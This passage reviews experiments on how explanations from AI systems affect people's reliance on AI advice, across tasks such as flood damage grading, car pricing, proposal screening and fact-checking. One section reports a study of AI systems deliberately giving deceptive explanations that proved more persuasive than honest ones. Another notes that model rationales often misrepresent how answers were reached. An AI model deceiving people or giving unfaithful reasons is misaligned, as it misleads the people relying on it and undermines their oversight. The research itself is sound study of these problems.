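Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people opened at least one source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. They clicked slightly less often when the response also gave reasons (for right answers, 25.0% with reasons and 28.2% without), though chance could explain the difference.

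When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% for those who had no sources. People chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants opened them more often. Those who opened sources also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one.

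The experiment used good links, which favours sources. Kim and colleagues point out that real systems sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the systems' statements. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a bad link could add to overreliance if nobody opens it.

#### Contradictions as a warning

Three of the 12 texts defending wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 texts defending right answers did. One began by agreeing that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

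A contradiction was therefore a reliable sign that the answer was wrong, and anyone could find it without knowing the subject. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory reasons, 83.3% of those with consistent reasons, and about 73% of those with no reasons. So the contradictions did little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of giving reasons.

This result comes from three questions, and the researchers didn't choose which texts would contain a contradiction. People may have found those three questions easier for other reasons. Still, several participants mentioned the contradictions when explaining why they rejected an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. Such a highlight would give the reader something to check, unlike one that marks the most influential words.

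### Agreement that means nothing

People who treat contradiction as a warning may also treat consistency as reassurance. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.1. The researchers varied whether people saw written reasons and whether they saw the AI's separate judgments of the price, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical specifications. When people saw both the reasons and the separate judgments, each judgment came with its own reason.

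| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With reasons | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and reasons | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Reasons increased the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate verdicts. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance because they count every correct decision as appropriate. But, as the first section reported, reasons did not help people reject wrong advice. Between the first row and the last, people's acceptance of right advice rose by about 10 points and their acceptance of wrong advice by about 8, which is close to what would happen if they had become more willing to accept any advice.

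Showing people that the separate verdicts agreed raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing a disagreement changed almost nothing. The researchers had expected the verdicts to help most in that case, since a conflict might prompt people to look more closely at the car.

Agreement between the separate verdicts was not evidence that the overall advice was right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which gives agreement a likelihood ratio of 1. Participants may have thought of the two verdicts as independent evidence, but both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An analyst would face the same danger if a flood AI displayed one verdict based on the walls and another based on the roof.

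In real use, agreement between verdicts might be a sign that the advice is right, and people would then be justified in trusting it more. This experiment deliberately removed that connection, and participants couldn't discover that agreement didn't indicate correct advice because they never learned whether their decisions were correct. Designers should measure how often the advice is right when the verdicts agree before they display the agreement.

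The written reasons had a similar weakness, because they contained no new facts about the car. The researchers had told GPT-5.1 to argue for its verdict from the photographs or specifications it was given, and participants could see these too. The text might draw attention to a dent or high mileage, but participants already had that information. Mishra and colleagues conclude that information about how a system reached its advice isn't evidence about the case.

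### Turning down good proposals

The experiments so far used tasks that participants had no stake in. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people screening real proposals in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 228 evaluators decided which of 48 proposals should advance in a global challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for solutions to social problems. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and names GPT-4 as the source of the advice.

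Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. Evaluators complied most when a rationale was persuasive and the AI's judgements on different criteria were consistent. These results fit those for the car verdicts.

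Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluators who received AI recommendations made better decisions than those who didn't, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes what appears to be a later analysis of the same experiment, in which the researchers find that only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales made evaluators follow wrong recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers think evaluators read the rationale instead of checking the proposal themselves.

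This kind of error is especially harmful in screening, because a good proposal that fails the first screening usually gets no second chance, while a weak one that advances can still be rejected at the next stage. An accuracy figure can therefore understate the harm from accepting more of the AI's advice if the additional advice accepted is mostly to reject proposals.

The panel's decisions are a reasonable standard, but they are opinions about early-stage ideas. Nobody knew which proposals would succeed, so evaluators could not have fully verified the advice from any rationale. A rationale could still have included a claim they could check, such as that a proposal lacked a budget, but the results give no sign that this helped evaluators overall.

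This experiment also used an older AI than GPT-5.1, and a newer model would probably recommend fewer wrong rejections. But people in the used-car experiment showed the same willingness to follow explained advice from GPT-5.1, so better models don't seem to have removed the problem.

### When the reason is wrong and the advice is right

An AI can give the right answer for a false reason. The flood AI might correctly grade a house as having major damage but give the reason that fire destroyed the roof, when the roof is intact and the damage is to the walls. An analyst who notices the mistake may reject the correct grade. If she doesn't notice, she accepts the correct grade but also believes the false reason.

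In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues studied 136 people with different levels of experience in identifying birds. Participants named the species in each photograph on their own, then answered again with the AI's advice and an explanation. One group got explanations in words, and another got example photographs. Everyone saw some correct and some incorrect explanations. The researchers found that incorrect explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026), which reviews this line of research, people classified birds less accurately with incorrect explanations, and non-experts were affected most.

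The difference between experts and others fits the drink-driving experiments, in which the wrong app misled people less often when they knew the subject.

Rejecting advice because its explanation is false can be reasonable, depending on how often false explanations accompany right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI grades 100 houses, gets 80 right, and gives a false reason for 10% of its right grades and 40% of its wrong ones (invented figures). That makes 8 false reasons among the 80 right grades and 8 among the 20 wrong ones, so a false reason lowers the probability that a grade is right from 80% to 50%. An analyst who spots one should look at the house again, but she has no good grounds to reject the grade outright.

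The harm from false explanations can continue after people stop using the AI. In a separate experiment, Spitzer and other colleagues had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with the help of written explanations. When false explanations accompanied correct advice, people learned faulty ways of reasoning about the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* summarises the results: incorrect explanations impaired people's performance both with the AI and when they later did the task alone.

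Measures of reliance can miss this kind of damage. Suppose the flood AI correctly grades a house as badly damaged "because the roof is dark". The analyst accepts the grade, which counts as appropriate reliance. If she then starts grading houses by roof colour, she will make mistakes when she has no AI. She will also be less able to catch the AI's errors later, because she checks its explanations against her own knowledge, which this explanation has made worse.

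### Good arguments for false claims

A system can also give false reasons for a false answer, either by mistake or because someone has told it to deceive. Danry and colleagues tested deliberate deception in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). In their experiment, 1,192 people made 23,840 judgements with an AI that was supposed to help them assess information but sometimes called false information true or true information false.

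Deceptive labels were more persuasive with an explanation than alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Greater trust in AI didn't consistently make people more vulnerable to deception, and a stronger tendency to think before answering didn't consistently protect them.

People did find deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its reasons are. "The river flows north of the town, so this house is sound" is invalid, because the house could be unsound even if the river does flow north of the town. Validity is useful to readers because they can often judge it without knowing whether the reasons are true. The same is true of the contradictions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

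But a valid argument can still have a false conclusion, as in "Every house beside standing water has weak walls. This house is beside standing water. Therefore its walls are weak." The first statement is false, and so is the conclusion when the argument is applied to the sound house with the pond. An analyst who checked only the logic would accept it. To catch the error, she has to know something about ponds and floods or compare the two images.

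Self-contradiction may also become a rarer warning sign, because language models will probably contradict themselves less often as they improve at reasoning, even when they defend a wrong answer. The remaining errors would then be in the facts, which are harder for a reader to check without a source. A deceptive adviser can also choose valid arguments.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter* cites conflicting results on trust. In some experiments, explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, while in others, nonsensical or poor explanations reduced it. A plausible reason is that readers easily notice nonsense but can't tell whether a well-written explanation is true when they don't know the subject.

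### Do the reasons show how the model reached its answer?

In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had arrived at its answers. Some thought so because the response cited sources, and others because it set out a calculation step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that look like explanations because people find those useful.

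The sceptics had good reason for doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* cites several recent studies that found language models' explanations often don't reflect the process behind their answers, and others that showed people can easily get models to justify incorrect information. In Wright's account, the researchers in the proposal-screening experiment also warned in 2026 that a rationale may sound like reasoning without representing the process that produced the recommendation.

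A language model writes its response one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before. In the experiment, ChatGPT usually gave the answer first and the supporting details afterwards, so those details can't have helped produce the answer. They might still reflect something that did, but nothing guarantees it. Steps that a model writes before it answers can influence the answer, and the work on attribution graphs described earlier found that part of the input's influence does pass through them. But the written steps may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

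The reasons for Theta's answers are an extreme case because the researchers chose the answer and then asked ChatGPT to justify it. The text therefore could not describe how a model had reached that answer. Participants couldn't see this and rated the justifications highly.

As Fok and Weld argue, faithfulness matters less for a single decision. The analyst grading one house can check a claim about its walls against the images, even if something else led the AI to its advice.

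But the agency that has to decide whether to use the AI in another region needs to know what the AI responds to. Suppose the written reasons always mention cracked walls, but the AI responds to brown water in the street. Every claim about cracks may be true in the first town, where the flood left brown water around the houses it damaged. In a region where earthquakes crack walls and leave the streets dry, the same AI could miss most of the damage. Checking the reasons house by house in the first town would not have revealed this. The agency would have to change the inputs and see how the advice changes, for example by giving the AI images of cracked houses on dry streets.

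## Does it help to show evidence against the advice as well as for it?

The explanations in most of these experiments gave reasons for the AI's answer and none against it. Miller (2023) argues that this is a mistake in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He proposes that a system should usually give evidence for and against each answer the person is considering and let them choose, rather than recommend an answer. He calls this *evaluative AI*.

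Miller compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always gives you an opinion about the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you name. Prudence never gives you an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though what people say they like has been a poor guide to what helps them.

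His worked example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. With a flood tool of this kind, the analyst would select "major damage" herself instead of receiving it as advice. The tool would then list the water against the walls as evidence for that grade and the intact roof as evidence against it. She could then do the same for "moderate damage".

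### The case for withholding the recommendation

Miller's main argument is that ordinary explanations address the wrong question. The analyst wants to know what happened to the house, but with an explanation of the AI's advice, she ends up working out why the AI gave that grade. Evidence for and against each grade bears directly on her decision.

He also argues that evaluative AI suits the way experts think. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and others, experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence that supports or refutes each one. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. That is a good reason to look for negative evidence,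 but it doesn't show that people benefit in the same way when software provides it.

Finally, people can't blindly follow a recommendation they haven't seen. Other researchers have tried to prevent blind agreement by making people wait before they see the advice. Miller objects that this is still Bluster, who has merely paused before giving an opinion. The person still gets help only with the answer the AI prefers.

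### The case against

Miller himself raises the objections that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that those who use it will probably have to think harder. He replies that people may pay more attention when they control which options to examine, and that a good tool would still save work by ruling out unlikely options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that uses his framework, also notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

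A recommendation can also make someone reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied urgent medical decisions and found that trained staff made better decisions with AI summaries and recommendations than with no AI. The paper suggests that summaries alone may not have challenged their first view as a conflicting recommendation can. Evaluative AI partly addresses this problem by listing evidence against the person's own idea, but someone in a hurry may read only the evidence in favour.

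The most serious drawback arises when the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI is right about 95 houses in 100 and the analyst, weighing the evidence herself, is right about 85, withholding its grade leads to ten more wrong grades per 100 houses. Miller limits his proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, with time to explore the options, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. So an analyst with a whole town to grade may be better off with recommendations, and evaluative AI would suit the few houses where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

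### Weighing the evidence

To list evidence for and against a grade, software needs a way to measure it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use *weight of evidence*, an older statistical measure that other researchers had adapted for explaining AI. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x,

weight(h, x) = ln [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

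Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, evidence with a negative weight counts against it, and evidence with zero weight makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so adding the total weight to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the new odds.

Suppose water touching the walls is three times as likely at a house with major damage as at one without, and an intact roof is half as likely (these figures are invented). Their weights are ln 3, or +1.10, and ln 0.5, or −0.69, which add up to +0.41. If the odds of major damage started even, they are now 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.

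The analyst learns more from this than from a heatmap. She can see that the roof counts against major damage, and that the two pieces of evidence together leave the grade in serious doubt. If there are only two grades, though, she learns nothing more by selecting the other one, because the weights for "no major damage" are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

Adding the weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among houses with major damage and among houses without it. A mud line on the wall may also be three times as likely at a house with major damage as at one without it. But if the mud line appears exactly when water touches the walls, the analyst learns nothing new from it. Adding another 1.10 for it would wrongly raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.82.

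With three or more grades, the sum can be slightly wrong even when the evidence is independent within each grade. "Not major damage" then includes both moderately damaged and undamaged houses. Among these houses, those with water are more likely to be moderately damaged, and so more likely to have cracked walls, which means water and cracks are not independent.

### What a causal account would add

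The weights are still scores for features, and Le and colleagues describe them as similar to feature importance. Like SHAP scores, they are the same whether the water is from the flood or an old pond, so a sound house with a pond and an intact roof would also get +0.41.

Adding the pond as another feature doesn't fix this. If ponds are as common at damaged houses as at undamaged ones, a pond has a weight of zero and the total stays the same. But a pond explains the water, so the water's weight should fall to zero once the analyst knows that the pond was always there.

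| Evidence | Total weight | Odds of major damage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water touching the walls | +1.10 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Water and intact roof | +0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Water, intact roof and pond, each weighed separately | +0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Water, intact roof and pond, with the pond explaining the water | −0.69 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |

Only a causal account of where the water came from justifies the last row. With that account, the analyst knows which weights depend on each other and has a reason to look at the earlier image.

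Le and colleagues leave some room for such knowledge. Their version of the total multiplies each weight by a number for how important the person thinks the feature is. Their example is a doctor who ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, however strongly the software weighs it. An analyst who knows about the pond could likewise set the water's importance to zero, but nothing in the list of weights would prompt her to.

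In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest basing the proposal instead on computational argumentation, in which software represents how arguments support or attack each other. For example, "That water is an old pond" could count against the argument based on the water. Their position paper sets out a research programme but doesn't test it.

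Le's group has also applied weight of evidence to images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets a user choose one of seven skin-lesion diagnoses, then marks patterns in the image and gives each a weight for or against that diagnosis. On 140 test images, the tool's models were about as accurate as the ordinary image networks they were built on. The paper doesn't test whether people diagnose better with the tool.

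### Guessing house prices

Le and colleagues tested the weights with 302 adults recruited online, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. The explanations were based on a simple statistical model that treats features as independent. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

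One group saw the model's prediction and the weights for and against it. A second group saw the same weights but was not told the prediction or which price range the weights referred to. The third saw the weights for all three price ranges, also without the prediction.

| | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.290 |
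| Evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for every price range | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence for every price range agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than the group that saw the prediction, and with slightly fewer right ones. Their agreement rate was 22 percentage points higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the prediction group. So they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, the same kind of improvement that explanation B made in the first section. Every group took about 18 minutes over the whole task.

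Overreliance seems to have fallen because the prediction was hidden, since it fell just as far in the group that saw only the unlabelled evidence. But that group also disagreed with many correct predictions. Showing evidence for all three ranges restored most of the agreement with correct predictions without restoring agreement with wrong ones. No group saw the prediction together with evidence for every range, so the experiment can't show whether the prediction has to be hidden to get this benefit.

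The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their results. It is the average squared difference between the likelihood a person gave an answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. The third group scored significantly better than the others. But anyone who gave every answer a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25, regardless of how many were right. Even the third group did worse than that, so its members were still overconfident.

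A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. The agreement rates don't establish how many answers were correct either, because a person who rejects one wrong price range may then choose another wrong one. But they do show how much depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the agreement rates for right and wrong predictions each stayed the same whatever the model, and half of the people who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right range. Showing evidence for every range would then produce more correct decisions than a recommendation only if the model were right less than about 61% of the time. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right range, the limit would be about 76%, and many systems in use are more accurate than that.

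### What participants said they relied on

Le and colleagues had another 95 people do the same task and explain each answer in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for every price range mentioned using the evidence more often than the other groups did. Those who saw the model's prediction tended to check it against the facts about the house. One of them rejected the prediction because it didn't seem to account for the building's age. People who saw unlabelled evidence often gave up on the weights and used only the facts about the house.

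People who saw the evidence for every range could also tell when the model was unsure. For one house, the weights were mixed for both "low" and "medium", and several participants said that either could be right. One chose "medium" because the house's age weighed strongly against "low". They could not have compared the two ranges if they had seen only the weights for the model's favoured answer.

But the same display could be badly misleading. For one house, every weight for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

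The danger is hard to avoid when all the evidence comes from one model. If the prior odds are equal, the model's prediction is the answer with the highest total weight, so an analyst who isn't shown the prediction can still work it out by adding up the weights. When the model is wrong about a house, its evidence for and against every answer can be wrong in the same direction. The analyst needs something from outside the model, such as the earlier image, to detect the error.

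The participants didn't need any expertise, and Le and colleagues expect that experts would use such a tool differently.

### The same accuracy with different errors

A newer experiment found no gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in the UK judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading ones. GPT-4 produced the AI's outputs, which the researchers set to be right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and one explored evidence without a recommendation. The other three saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

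Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, including when measured with Brier scores. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Miller had predicted that exploring evidence this way would take more effort, but the house-price experiment did not find this.

The recommendations did change which mistakes people made. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones, then

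sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

Here Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose an analyst reports major damage at 84% of the ruined houses and 16% of the sound ones, which gives her a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. If she becomes more willing to report major damage, she might report it at 93% of the ruined houses and 31% of the sound ones. Her sensitivity is still 2, but her threshold has fallen to −0.5.

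Thresholds were lower than in the group without AI by 0.19 for people given a recommendation, 0.34 for those given a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 for those given a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives. The tools apparently did little to counteract the recommendation. For people given the tools but no recommendation, the threshold was only 0.09 lower, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups.

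Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias. Whether that bias does harm depends on where people start and how serious each kind of mistake is. The baseline threshold was 1.16, so people without AI seem to have been very reluctant to say that a theme was present. A small shift towards saying yes would still have left them cautious. The difference between the thresholds with a plain recommendation and without one is also small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. The experiment supports the claim that recommendations change people's standards more strongly than the claim that showing evidence alone leads to better decisions.

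### Giving people the documents

Another way to show both sides is to let people read the sources the AI used. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people recruited online. Each saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model, labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

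One group saw an ordinary explanation that used the documents to justify the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty that showed where passages in the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
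| With ordinary explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| With explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one, and the explanations made no significant difference to either rate. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but the small difference in that direction could easily be due to chance. Some participants found these explanations confusing, and the windmill example shows why. It cites one passage as increasing the model's certainty and two more from the same document as reducing it.

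All but three people opened at least one document, whereas participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. The documents here were on the same screen, and the ordinary explanations referred to them by number. People with either kind of explanation were less likely to open every document, so the explanations may have replaced some of the reading. People who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less (a correlation of −0.29).

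Warren and colleagues think people judged the verdicts well because they had access to the documents. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, since every group had access. In a pilot, some people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. If two short documents are enough to settle a claim, an explanation can add little.

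The new question also made caution easy, because people could choose "do more research" without having to do any. That answer counted as right whenever the verdict was wrong, even if the person did not suspect an error. In practice, there would soon be too few inspectors if an analyst sent every doubtful house for further study.

Showing both sides worked better in a more direct test. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports that people in an earlier fact-checking experiment relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave them both reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false.

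### Contrasting the advice with the person's likely choice

An explanation can also mention an alternative only to argue against it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested such explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They proposed that people learn more when an explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make.

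The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The screen showed an explanation that many people would choose resistance training for her but the AI suggested pilates, because resistance training mainly builds muscle while pilates also improves flexibility. A model trained on other people's answers predicted which exercise people would choose, and GPT-4 wrote the explanation. The advice came from a simulated AI that was right on 10 of 14 cases.

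Everyone did five cases alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The next table shows the share of correct answers in the 14 cases with help and in the last five, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
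| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice did significantly better on their own afterwards than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice. The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Seeing the contrast did not significantly reduce accuracy while people had the AI. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking benefited more.

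The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. Every group with AI accepted between 53% and 60% of its wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked on the same cases without it.

The study's design partly explains this result. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the predicted choice shown beside it was wrong too, and usually worse. Participants were comparing two bad exercises, with an explanation of why the AI's was better. The researchers think the result might differ if the predicted choice were the better one. But the explanation would still favor the AI's suggestion, so participants would have to reject an argument for the wrong answer.

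Asking people for their own answer first didn't help either, although it had reduced overreliance in earlier studies. The researchers suspect that people find an explanation especially persuasive when it says why their own choice is inferior. This kind of explanation is still what Miller calls Bluster, though it now anticipates the person's likely answer.

The gain in skill could still matter for later decisions, since people who know more about a task have more to check an explanation against. The researchers measured the gain immediately after the session, so they can't say how long it lasts. They also didn't test whether the people who learned the most later caught more of the AI's mistakes.
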